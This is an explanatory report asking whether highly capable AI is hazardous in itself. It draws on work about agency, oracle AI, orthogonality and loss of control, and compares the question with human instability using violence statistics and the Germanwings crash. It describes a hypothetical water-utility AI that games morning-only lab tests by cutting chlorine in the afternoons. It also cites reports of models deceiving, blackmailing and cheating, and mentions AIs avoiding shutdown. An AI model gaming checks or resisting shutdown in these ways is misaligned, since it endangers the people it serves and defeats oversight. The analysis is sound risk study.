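# Is Intelligence Itself Dangerous? Capable Minds, Unstable Aims and AI That Never Acts

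## The claim and the terms it depends on

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) argue that any highly capable mind is a hazard, whatever its makers intended. They compare such a mind to a brilliant but unstable person, who can do far more damage than an unstable person of ordinary ability. Some extend the argument to an AI that never acts and only thinks or answers questions. Critics reply that thinking hurts nobody, and that any danger comes from what a machine has access to and what it is trying to do.

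An AI model with an expert's knowledge of chemistry could be used in very different ways without any change in what it knows. An engineer could run it on a computer with no network connection, let it work through problems for a day, and erase the results without reading them. A company could let the public type questions to it and read its answers. A laboratory could give it an email account, a budget and control of the equipment, and leave it to pursue a research target for a week.

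The sealed run harms nobody, since nothing the model works out reaches anyone. The laboratory run is clearly hazardous, because a bad aim or a serious mistake leads directly to orders, messages and reactions. People disagree most about the question service, where the model moves nothing itself but a reader may mix what its answer describes. The hazard therefore depends heavily on how the model is connected to the world, but also on what it knows, since a model that knew no chemistry couldn't tell the reader what to mix.

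In late 2026 more than a billion people use AI systems, mostly through conversation, so most use resembles the question service. A growing number of systems work more like the laboratory run. A companion report on risk management to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies these systems as a rapidly growing source of risks.

### Intelligence, goals and means

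Intelligence here means the ability to model the world and work out what would achieve a given end, whatever that end is. Planning a bank robbery and planning a vaccination campaign draw on the same ability. Some authors use a broader definition. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, starts from the premise that intelligence implies the ability to achieve goals, and infers that machines well above the human level would hold a risky advantage in power. If intelligence includes the ability to achieve goals, a highly intelligent machine is powerful by definition, and we can conclude that it is dangerous without examining any particular case. The narrower definition leaves open whether such a machine is dangerous.

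Goal-directedness is the tendency of a system to choose its outputs for the results they will produce. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program passes this test because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs does not pass if its developers score it only on the accuracy of its probabilities. If the developers give cats twice the weight of dogs, Bengio and colleagues would say that the program now has a preference. Their test is a little looser than the definition above, because the reweighted program favours one label but does not choose labels for their results.

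Language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, show how a system can become goal-directed. A model trained only to predict human text has no goal in this sense, as Bengio and colleagues point out. It typically becomes goal-directed later, when developers train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Even without that later training, a user can write a goal into the prompt, and the model will write roughly what a person with that goal would write. Whether a model is goal-directed can therefore depend on how people use it as well as how developers built it.

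A system's affordances are what it can do in its situation through its outputs, tools, permissions and connections. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, a form of paralysis, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances and so cannot act on the world. The example fits only the complete form of the condition, because many patients can still blink or move their eyes, and some have used those movements to answer questions and dictate letters. The question service likewise has a very narrow channel to the world, while the sealed run has none.

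An agent combines intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances to change the world. Each comes in degrees, so a system can be more or less of an agent. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an agent more practically as an AI that, with little to no human oversight, makes plans to achieve goals, carries out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interacts with its environment, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents. The lack of oversight matters in practice because having a person approve each step gives them a chance to catch an assistant's errors, even though its abilities stay the same.

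Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three properties to pose the dangers that chiefly concern them, and that removing any one would be enough to deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The claim leaves open what it takes for an AI to cause other kinds of harm. For example, Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could use a system with no goals of its own to design a biological weapon or write propaganda for an election.

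### Hazard, risk and misalignment

A hazard is something able to cause harm. Risk adds how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. A can of petrol in a garage is a hazard, and the risk it poses depends on whether anyone smokes near it and whether anyone sleeps upstairs. Bengio and colleagues insist on separating likelihood from severity because people tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic even when the consequences would be enormous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control, the leading example, as a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity. It traces experts' disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them.

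The petrol can example also helps with an ambiguity in the chemistry example. Someone who calls the model hazardous in all three uses is probably thinking of the model itself, which anyone with access could connect to a laboratory tomorrow, while someone who calls the sealed run harmless is thinking of the whole arrangement, including the locked door. They can both be right, but an argument that moves from one sense to the other without making the switch clear proves less than it seems to.

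An AI is misaligned when it pursues ends, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes misalignment more simply as a system not doing what we intended. Misalignment and harm often occur separately. A chatbot that flatters its users against its developers' wishes is misaligned but usually does little damage. A system that gives a poisoner exactly the help he hoped for has done what its user intended, whatever its developers wanted.

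In this report, a person or machine is unstable if liable to shift from acceptable to harmful conduct without reliable warning. The word doesn't imply a medical diagnosis. A machine that always behaved badly would be misaligned but not unstable, and it would be much easier to catch than an unstable one.

### The argument in four steps

The argument that capable minds are hazards usually appears as an analogy or a passing remark. The reconstruction below separates its steps so that readers can accept some and reject others.

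1. A capable mind can do great harm if its aims or judgement go wrong.
2. In people, aims and judgement sometimes do go wrong, without reliable warning.
3. Humans know less about securing good aims and judgement in machines than in people.
4. So a capable machine is a hazard until someone shows otherwise.

The closest published statement of the claim is in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He suggests that models could develop personalities in training that people would describe as "psychotic, paranoid, violent, or unstable" in a human. He thinks the possibility that "intelligence, agency, coherence, and poor controllability" occur together is enough for concern, even if models do not seek power. Coherence here means the ability to stick to one course of behaviour over time.

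That claim is narrower than the reconstruction. Amodei lists agency as an ingredient, and the essay concerns systems that can use the internet and work alone for days or weeks. The passage doesn't support calling a system that only answers questions a hazard on the same grounds. Amodei also denies that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, and calls it a real risk with a measurable probability. A reader who accepts all of this may still reject step 4 for a machine that only talks.

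Step 3 has the most direct support. Amodei describes training as closer to growing something than to building it. Developers want a model to follow instructions, but the process is more an art than a science. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways it can fail. In goal misspecification, developers state a goal that can be read in several ways, and the AI pursues a reading that nobody meant. In goal misgeneralization, the goal may be stated perfectly, but the AI learns a different one that produces the right behaviour throughout training and testing, and the difference appears only in use. The second failure matters for the comparison with people, because the AI's good conduct before then would have given no warning.

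Amodei also sets out the opposing view, which holds that an AI trained to do as people ask has no more source for a murderous impulse than a robot vacuum cleaner does. He replies that companies have already seen deception, blackmail and cheating from models that they were trying to make obedient. This establishes that training can produce conduct nobody asked for, but it doesn't show that such conduct would be frequent or severe outside a test.

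Steps 1 to 3 do not establish step 4 without a further rule about who has to prove what. A regulator treats a new medicine as unsafe until trials show otherwise, but nobody treats a new neighbour that way, even though neighbours too can go wrong without warning. The analogy with people therefore provides the evidence in step 2 but does not justify the burden of proof in step 4. Bengio and colleagues offer a possible justification, the precautionary principle. They present it as common sense that when the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown, people should proceed with caution and evaluate the risk before taking it. The principle is easiest to defend for the most powerful systems. For a modest system, "hazard until shown otherwise" may mean only that it is hazardous in the way people already accept that ladders and cars are.

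AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* is a wiki page that lays out the more familiar case for expecting AI to threaten humanity's existence. It assumes that people will build machines at least as capable as any human at nearly every task, and that nobody will take further special action against the danger. The argument then concerns agents with bad goals and the competence to achieve them. AI Impacts judges it "suggestive but not watertight". The four steps above assume much less. They require neither a superhuman machine nor settled malice, and they support only the weaker conclusion that there is a hazard, which need not be catastrophic.

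### Three ways to resist it

Some critics object to step 1 because they think intelligence alone is harmless. They argue that working out how to do something is different from wanting to do it or having the power to do it. On the definitions above, they are right about the sealed run. But step 1 already includes the condition that aims or judgement go wrong, so they need to show that a capable machine could lack aims, or could have bad ones without the means to act on them.

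Others grant that a machine might have bad aims but doubt that it could do "great harm". They hold that it could do little unless it designed more capable successors or acquired resources such as money and computing power. People who expect a machine to try this often rely on two ideas. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs a better one in turn. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, are useful for very different goals. If serious harm does depend on steps like these, evidence that a system cannot take them would be strong evidence that it could not do such harm.

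The remaining reply is that an AI that does not act cannot hurt anyone. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* questions whether an AI that only answers questions would pose no risk of its own. The paper first grants that it would seem to pose none, apart from two other dangers: its owners might use it for selfish or destructive ends, and an answer might be dangerous in itself.

The standard term for such a machine is an oracle, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". An answer is an output that somebody reads, so an oracle has at least one affordance, and the sealed run in the chemistry example is not an oracle. The definition does not restrict an oracle's goals. It includes oracles that are indifferent to what happens after they answer and oracles that choose their answers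 for their effects. The question-answering system that Bengio and colleagues propose has restricted affordances and is also designed to have no goals.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". They are concerned with machines far more intelligent than people, which would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. The companion paper from Oxford states the comparison more firmly, calling oracles strictly safer than general AIs. Both papers' conclusions rest on argument rather than observation, because the machines they discuss did not exist at the time.

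Nine years later, Kenton and colleagues asked the question about existing systems, without assuming human-level intelligence. They looked at language agents, their name for machine learning systems that can only produce text. They agreed that such systems are arguably safer than ones that take physical actions, but disputed the perception that text alone can do little serious harm, citing deceptive and manipulative language. They set aside malicious use, which can cause harm even when a system answers accurately, to concentrate on harm that follows from a designer's mistake.

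## Whether intelligence alone makes a mind dangerous

Step 1 of the argument is that a capable mind can do great harm if its aims or judgement go wrong. Some people would drop that condition and call intelligence itself dangerous, so that a mind becomes more dangerous simply by getting better at working things out. One way to test this stronger claim is to separate intelligence from the things that usually accompany it and see what harm is left.

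### The three parts of agency

LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI designed to be safe from the start, has built its research programme around separating intelligence from the other parts of agency. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, call affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence the three pillars of agency. A weighing scale has very few affordances, since it can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. In the paper, intelligence includes learning and memory as well as reasoning.

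Fornasiere and colleagues start from the idea that removing any one pillar "substantially reduces" the associated risks. Bengio and colleagues had earlier made a stronger claim, that removing a single pillar eliminates agency altogether. Bengio and colleagues still restricted two pillars in their own design, on the grounds that agency comes in degrees and safety measures need redundancy.

Suppose a city puts an AI in charge of its water supply. The AI can open and close valves, set the dose of chlorine and email the staff. The city has trained it to keep costs down while making sure the water passes its tests. It understands pipes, chemistry and the routines of the laboratory staff. It works out that the laboratory takes samples only in the mornings and starts cutting the chlorine every afternoon. Costs fall and the water still passes every test, but some residents fall ill.

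If the city removes the AI's affordances by disconnecting it from the valves, the email account and every screen, the AI can still work out the afternoon trick but can't change the water. The city would have no use for such a system, though, so in practice it would probably keep a screen on which the AI recommends doses. An engineer who trusted the recommendation could then carry out the trick. Disconnection therefore removes the danger only if it is complete, because anyone who can read the AI's output might act on it and cause harm.

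In the next case, the AI has its connections back but no goal. It predicts what any setting would do to the water, with no preference among the results. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a system like this has no reason to use its affordances in any particular direction. It would no longer use the afternoon trick, because nothing in it favours low costs over high ones. But an intruder could still ask which settings would poison the most people, and get a good answer. A subtler problem is that something still has to set the valves. If the engineers add a rule that picks the cheapest setting predicted to pass the tests, the combined system has a goal again, even though the predictor hasn't changed.

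The last case keeps the valves and the target but replaces the AI with a simple controller that adds chlorine whenever a sensor reads low. The controller will never discover the laboratory's timetable, but it can still hurt people. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller will go on adding chlorine until someone notices. Engineers can guard against this with a second sensor or a cap on the dose, which the controller cannot find a way round. Bengio and colleagues discuss a milder limit on intelligence, in which developers train an AI for one narrow task such as driving. They think people might operate narrow agents safely if the limits on the agents' abilities keep the risk of losing control small enough, although several narrow systems could still collude.

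The example counts against the claim that intelligence is hazardous in itself, because the disconnected AI is as intelligent as the full system and harms nobody. The simple controller has almost no intelligence and could still poison a city. But only the full system could devise and carry out the afternoon trick, which required access to the valves, a preference for low costs and the ability to notice a timetable.

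Intelligence and affordances are harder to separate in real systems. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper on what to expect from AI agents with general abilities, treats affordances as relations between an environment and a particular agent's abilities, so an agent can gain new ones through experience, practice or tools. With an email account, a simple alarm system can send alerts, but a system that understands people might be able to persuade the laboratory to change its timetable. An engineer can check which connections a system has, but what they make possible depends partly on the system's intelligence.

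Goals are difficult to pin down because, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out, we can describe every system with outputs as if it had a goal. We could even credit a rock with the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A common response, which the paper traces to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to ask how useful the description is. It adds nothing to our understanding of the rock, but it is useful for the water AI, because anyone who knew that the AI favoured low costs could predict that it would exploit the next gap in the testing. Since usefulness comes in degrees, it is harder to certify that a system has no goals than that it has no network connection.

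Some philosophers also question whether general intelligence can exist without autonomy. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, discusses an argument that it can, based on the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers only when asked. It finds the argument too thin to answer the concern. The oracle is intelligent on the narrow definition. Someone who thinks a mind must also set its own goals is using a more demanding concept of intelligence, and will naturally find intelligence more alarming.

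### Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that we cannot count on greater intelligence to make a system safer by leading it to good goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. Bostrom asks readers to imagine a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where almost every point is a possible mind. One such mind would be vastly more intelligent than any human and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

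Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so skill at searching doesn't determine the goal. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that a brilliant mind would not necessarily discover moral truths and act on them. If David Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire, such a mind could know moral truths and still not act on them. Bostrom welcomes Hume's support but does not rely on it. Even if moral facts move anyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever else that understanding requires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of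 a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. We might call him irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. It implies that we can't assume intelligence would make a machine good. But it doesn't support the claim that intelligence is dangerous in itself, because if goals vary independently of intelligence, then intelligence doesn't push final goals in a harmful direction either. To argue that trouble is likely, Bostrom also needs the instrumental convergence thesis.

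### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual case for existential risk, meaning a risk to the survival of humanity, uses "intelligence" in two senses. As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first concerns general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, at a much higher level. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

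Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of intelligence throughout doesn't rescue the case. Suppose both premises concern general intelligence. People have it, and they sometimes question their goals on ethical grounds and change them. A machine with far more of it should be able to do the same, so we can no longer assume that its intelligence is compatible with every goal. Now suppose both premises concern instrumental intelligence. Programs that play the board game Go already have this at a superhuman level and threaten nobody, because they consider only moves on the board. To become a threat, such a program would have to consider things outside the game and realise, for instance, that it could not win if someone turned it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could realise this would not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

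The best reply comes from Olle Häggström (2021), who argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from concluding that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether killing all humans would be bad, but it could judge this only by how many games it wins. By that standard, the deaths would not be bad in themselves.

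The same difficulty arises when a machine reflects on its goals. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and would usually keep the one it had. Häggström gives an exception in which a more powerful machine offers it a mountain of paperclips for switching and threatens to destroy every paperclip if it refuses. The first machine would then change its goal, because doing so would result in more paperclips.

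Müller and Cannon could answer that killing everyone is objectively bad, whatever the program's goal. Häggström replies that the program might learn this and pursue its goal anyway. He accepts that his argument would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels an agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that all three are true, but concedes that his defence is somewhat circular because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals, which the three claims together would undermine.

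Häggström's reply is strongest for a machine built around one fixed goal. Today's language models learn from human writing and pick up goals from later training and from prompts, so they may have no goal as settled as making paperclips. They may be more like people, and Häggström leaves open whether people have final goals. Such a system might well revise its aims on reflection, as Müller and Cannon expect. But revision can make aims worse, and even a sincere interest in ethics would not guarantee human safety. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they do not endorse that view and add that extinction might not involve harming anyone.

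The dispute bears more on whether capable machines threaten human survival than on whether they are hazardous. Müller and Cannon concede that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant and perhaps catastrophic damage if people design or use it badly.

### Pinker's gadgets

The psychologist Steven Pinker also separates intelligence from goals, but he finds the separation reassuring. In an essay for *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". He argues that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent and must come from outside the system. For example, whether a basketball strategy is clever or stupid depends on whether the team is trying to win or lose.

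Pinker infers that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He therefore expects "just better and better gadgets", each with its own dangers, rather than an all-purpose superintelligence. A system designed to replace workers may cause mass unemployment, and one designed to fool people may help someone with bad intentions do so. He sees no reason to expect an intelligent tool to develop an "alpha-male lust for domination".

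Bostrom and Pinker both appeal to Hume. Bostrom concludes that a brilliant machine need not be kind, and Pinker that it need not be power-hungry, and they can both be right. How a particular machine behaves depends on where its goals come from. Pinker writes of goals being "built into" a system, which suggests more control than developers have. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes how systems trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes can quietly become goal-directed, a danger that now worries many researchers. Such a goal comes from outside the system's intelligence, as Pinker says goals must, but nobody has chosen it.

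In Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, José Luis Ricón disputes another of Pinker's claims, that "general intelligence" is a meaningless concept. He argues that Pinker's own definition makes the concept coherent. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to attain goals, so a system is more general if it can attain more of the goals someone might give it. People, monkeys and parrots can all learn to attain some goals, but only people can turn a description of a program into working code. A specialised system may beat a general one at its own task, as AlphaFold beats people at predicting the shapes of proteins. But a general system can recognise when a specialised one would help, and can design and use it.

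Aaronson offered Pinker a different example, a simulation of Albert Einstein that ran a thousand times faster than the original. He thought almost anyone would call it superintelligent. Pinker answered that speeding up scientists' thinking a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold, because they would still have to wait for experiments. In a follow-up that Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine but no single physiology could produce.

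As Pinker argued, the need to run experiments still limits how fast a clever machine could change the world. His prediction of separate gadgets has proved less accurate. In 2022 he observed that nobody was using the language model GPT-3 to write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake one. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay from 2026, describes AI systems writing business briefs, most of the code for a commercial programming tool, and new mathematical proofs. Language models of the same general kind now do all these jobs.

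Ricón, writing on Nintil, does not, however, think general ability is enough to make an AI dangerous. He notes that a small data centre running a superhuman AI could do nothing of interest in the Amazon jungle, and would be severely constrained in seventeenth-century London. It becomes dangerous in a society where customers can rent computing power almost anonymously and where it could impersonate people because they deal with one another through screens. Ricón answers Pinker on whether the idea of general ability makes sense, but he assumes a harmful goal for the sake of argument and leaves open how likely one is.

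### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that the debate should be about power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their ancient ancestors, but accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions have given them the power to alter the planet's climate.

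On this view, making an AI more capable does not by itself give it more control. An AI that learns to model the city's pipes twice as well controls no more valves than before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep rising, but they regard gaining power as a separate step, at which people can intervene. They would rather stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power than rely on making very powerful systems behave well.

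The economist E. Glen Weyl argued in a talk that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). If he is right, a machine could be smarter than any individual and still much weaker than the society around it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that intelligence has always gone together with power over the environment, since people needed intelligence to invent their tools. The essay grants that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, but points out that they can hire physicists. It concludes that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, because people also need goals and courage. The essay argues that an AI doesn't need courage, that people will give it goals by default, and that it can already use tools and hire both people and other AIs.

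Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* responds with the history of chess. After the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted teams of a human and a computer, and maintained for years that such a team could beat the strongest computer playing alone. By about 2013, according to the essay, the human on the team had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute computers' dominance in chess to speed, and believe that people are already close to the limit of what is possible in many fields where chance plays a large part. The essay counters with protein structure prediction, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before AlphaFold reached about 90%.

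These examples show that machines can stop needing human help at particular tasks, but not that this gives them power. A chess program that no longer needs a human partner still controls only its own pieces. The essay is more persuasive about what people are doing now. Software companies give AI systems access to their code because the systems have become good enough to be worth it. Capability therefore does lead to power, through the decisions of people who want work done. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people could decide differently, but for now they have strong incentives to grant this access.

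### Cause or multiplier

Intelligence often multiplies harm by making a system more effective at whatever it is doing, though it has no effect on the outside world if the system is completely disconnected. The comparison with multiplication is imperfect, because the simple chlorine controller can do serious harm with almost no intelligence. Intelligence can also prevent harm. Fornasiere and colleagues expect more capable systems to make fewer errors while posing even greater risks. An AI that understood the water system well would probably notice a stuck sensor, but the same understanding would help it find the gap in the laboratory's timetable. Greater intelligence makes accidents from ignorance less likely and a bad goal more damaging, so its overall effect depends on the goal and on what the system can reach.

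Intelligence is also a cause of some harms, in the ordinary sense that they would not have happened without it. Nobody would have fallen ill from the afternoon trick if the AI had been unable to connect the sampling times with the cost target. The other causes were the badly chosen target, the predictable tests and the unsupervised control of the valves. Fixing any one of these could have prevented the illness without making the AI less intelligent.

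The claim that intelligence is hazardous in itself therefore goes too far, but step 1 of the argument holds. Knowing how capable a system is helps us estimate how much damage it could do with a bad goal and enough access. To judge how likely that damage is, we also need to know what the system is trying to achieve and what people have connected it to.

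## What the comparison with unstable people shows

Step 2 of the argument is that people's aims and judgement sometimes go wrong without reliable warning. Large studies of illness, intelligence and violence support much less than the usual picture of someone brilliant, mentally ill and therefore violent would suggest. How much damage one capable person can do is a separate question, and a single air crash is better evidence on it than any average.

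### Psychosis and violence

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality through delusions, hallucinations or disorganised thinking, and schizophrenia is its best-known lasting form. *Schizophrenia and Violence* (Fazel, Gulati and colleagues, 2009) pooled 20 studies from 11 countries. Of the 18,423 people with schizophrenia or another psychosis, 9.9% had been violent, compared with 1.6% of about 1.7 million people in the general population. Most of the studies counted arrests or convictions, and the others used reports from patients or people who knew them.

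In 2022 Daniel Whiting, Fazel and colleagues published a larger review of 24 studies and 51,309 people with schizophrenia and related disorders. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, reported the review's main results. Both reviews use odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so here a ratio of 1 would mean no difference from the general population.

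| Group or outcome | Odds ratio, 2009 | Odds ratio, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Violence by men with psychosis | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Violence by women with psychosis | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| Violence, psychosis without substance misuse | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Violence, psychosis with substance misuse | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Homicide | 19.5 | 17.7 |

Drink and drugs make a large difference to the risk of violence. Fazel and colleagues found that people with both psychosis and a substance problem were about as likely to be violent as people with a substance problem alone. *Mental illness and reduction of gun violence and suicide* describes an American study from the 1990s that followed more than 1,000 psychiatric patients for a year after they left hospital. Those who did not misuse substances were no more violent than their neighbours. But many of them lived in poor, high-crime districts, where violence among the neighbours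 could have hidden an effect of illness.

The ratios probably overstate the effect of the illness itself. Most of the studies in the 2009 review counted violence before the diagnosis as well as after it, and few adjusted for poverty. One Swedish study compared people with schizophrenia to their own unaffected siblings and found an odds ratio of only 1.8. Still, the association doesn't disappear. *Risk of Subjection to Violence and Perpetration of Violence*, another large Swedish study, found that schizophrenia was the strongest risk factor for committing violence. It also found that people with psychiatric disorders in general were roughly three to four times more likely than their siblings both to commit violence and to suffer it.

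A high ratio can go with a low absolute risk. In the 2022 review's studies of official records, between 2.3% and 24.7% of men with these disorders were arrested or convicted for violence over periods of up to 35 years, as were at most 5.4% of women. The 2009 review put the risk of committing homicide at 0.3%, compared with 0.02% in the general population. Barring people with schizophrenia from responsible work to prevent killings would exclude about 997 people who would never kill for every three who would. Most violence would also continue. Fazel and colleagues had estimates from six studies of how much violent crime would fall if people with psychosis were no more violent than everyone else, and these ranged from 3% to 10%.

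A diagnosis is therefore a poor guide to who is dangerous, and "unstable" has to describe conduct. A man who drinks heavily and starts fights without warning is unstable in this sense even without a diagnosis, while a woman with schizophrenia who has behaved reliably for years is not. The psychiatrist Ronald Pies told The Hospitalist that heavy drinkers are much more dangerous to the public than the average patient.

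### Intelligence and violent crime

In Sweden, clever people commit less violence, the opposite of what we might expect if intelligence made people more likely to do harm. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by ...?*, followed 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975. At that time, nearly all Swedish men took a reasoning test when they were called up for military service at about 18, and the researchers matched the scores to court records up to 2009.

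The test used a nine-point scale with an average of 5. Men had more convictions for violence at each step down the scale. Among the pairs of brothers in the sample, men with no violent conviction averaged 5.2, while men with one averaged 3.8. Those convicted of homicide averaged 3.6, so even the most serious crimes in the records were not typically committed by clever men.

A hard childhood might explain both the low scores and the violence, so the researchers compared brothers, who share much of their upbringing. Across families, each extra point on the test went with a fall of 0.19 on the study's statistical scale for the tendency to violent crime. Between full brothers, the fall was 0.10. Some of this difference comes from errors in the test scores, which matter more when comparing two similar people. Frisell and colleagues conclude that things brothers share explain part of the link but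 not most of it. They could not rule out a role for other partly inherited traits, such as impulsiveness.

Frisell and colleagues caution that cleverer offenders may be harder to catch and better at deceiving a court, which would make the link look stronger than it is. They also note clinical studies suggesting that, among people with psychopathic personalities, the more intelligent may be more violent. They doubt that this has much influence on the overall pattern, but such people are close to the kind the argument is about. The study also did not cover fraud, reckless orders and other harm that a clever person can do without touching anyone.

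These results count against the claim that intelligence is dangerous, if that means it makes people more likely to be violent. But we can't simply assume the same is true of machines. Researchers often suppose that intelligence protects people by helping them do well at school, and that explanation wouldn't apply to a machine.

### The Germanwings crash

Convictions for violence are mostly for acts committed with the hands or a weapon. But on 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus killed himself and 149 other people by turning a dial. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of France's air accident investigators, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The plane was cruising at 38,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit. Half a minute later the co-pilot set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest value available.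 He did not answer the air traffic controllers, or the people who knocked on the cockpit door and then tried to break it down. Ten minutes after he turned the dial, the plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps.

The co-pilot's instructors had rated him above standard, but crashing the plane took very little skill. His ability mattered mainly because it had got him the job, since no airline leaves an untrained person alone at the controls. Software companies similarly give AI systems access to their code because the systems are capable.

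The people who designed the safeguards had planned for a pilot who collapsed or an attacker from the cabin. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that could resist an intruder. If a pilot fainted, the cabin crew could enter an emergency code that would open the door after 15 seconds. But anyone in the cockpit could block the code with a switch, so it didn't work against a pilot who wanted to keep the others out.

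Aviation medicine relies on a similar assumption. Its "1% rule" tolerates roughly a 1% chance per year that a pilot will become unable to fly, because a second pilot can take over. The BEA points out that this safeguard fails if the second pilot is outside the cockpit or the first is crashing the plane on purpose. It suggests a limit of 0.01% for mental disorders that could lead to a deliberate crash, but concedes that this may be difficult to achieve.

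There had been warnings. The co-pilot had severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and got his medical certificate back on condition that it would lapse if the illness returned. Medical examiners then saw him, usually once a year, and noticed nothing wrong. His symptoms came back in December 2014, about five months after his last examination. Two weeks before the crash, a private doctor suspected psychosis and referred him to a psychiatric hospital. Nobody told the airline or the aviation authority, and he didn't pass on all of his sick notes. On the outward flight that morning, while the captain was out of the cockpit, he repeatedly set the target altitude to 100 feet. This didn't change the plane's path, and French controllers couldn't see the setting on their screens.

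To the airline, he was unstable in the sense used here, because his conduct changed and no warning had reached the company. His doctors knew much more, so whether a person counts as unstable can depend on who is watching and whom they tell, as well as on the person. The case is not evidence against people with depression, which about a tenth of the population has experienced. Even with his medical file, the experts who advised the BEA could not make a firm diagnosis, although most thought the evidence fitted a psychotic depressive episode.

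Between examinations, the system relied on pilots to report their illnesses. The BEA notes that this makes little sense when the illness affects the judgement needed to report it. The co-pilot also risked losing his income and a career that he had borrowed about €41,000 to train for. German doctors could go to prison for up to a year for breaking confidentiality, and the law did not define when a danger was imminent enough to justify doing so.

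His silence was not unusual. Between 1992 and 1997, 1,200 pilots contacted an American advisory service after their doctors had diagnosed depression and recommended medication that would then have grounded them. About 60% said they would refuse the drugs and keep flying, and another 15% said they would take them in secret. Pilots who phone for advice may not be typical, but these answers suggest that a harsh penalty for admitting a problem can lead people to hide it.

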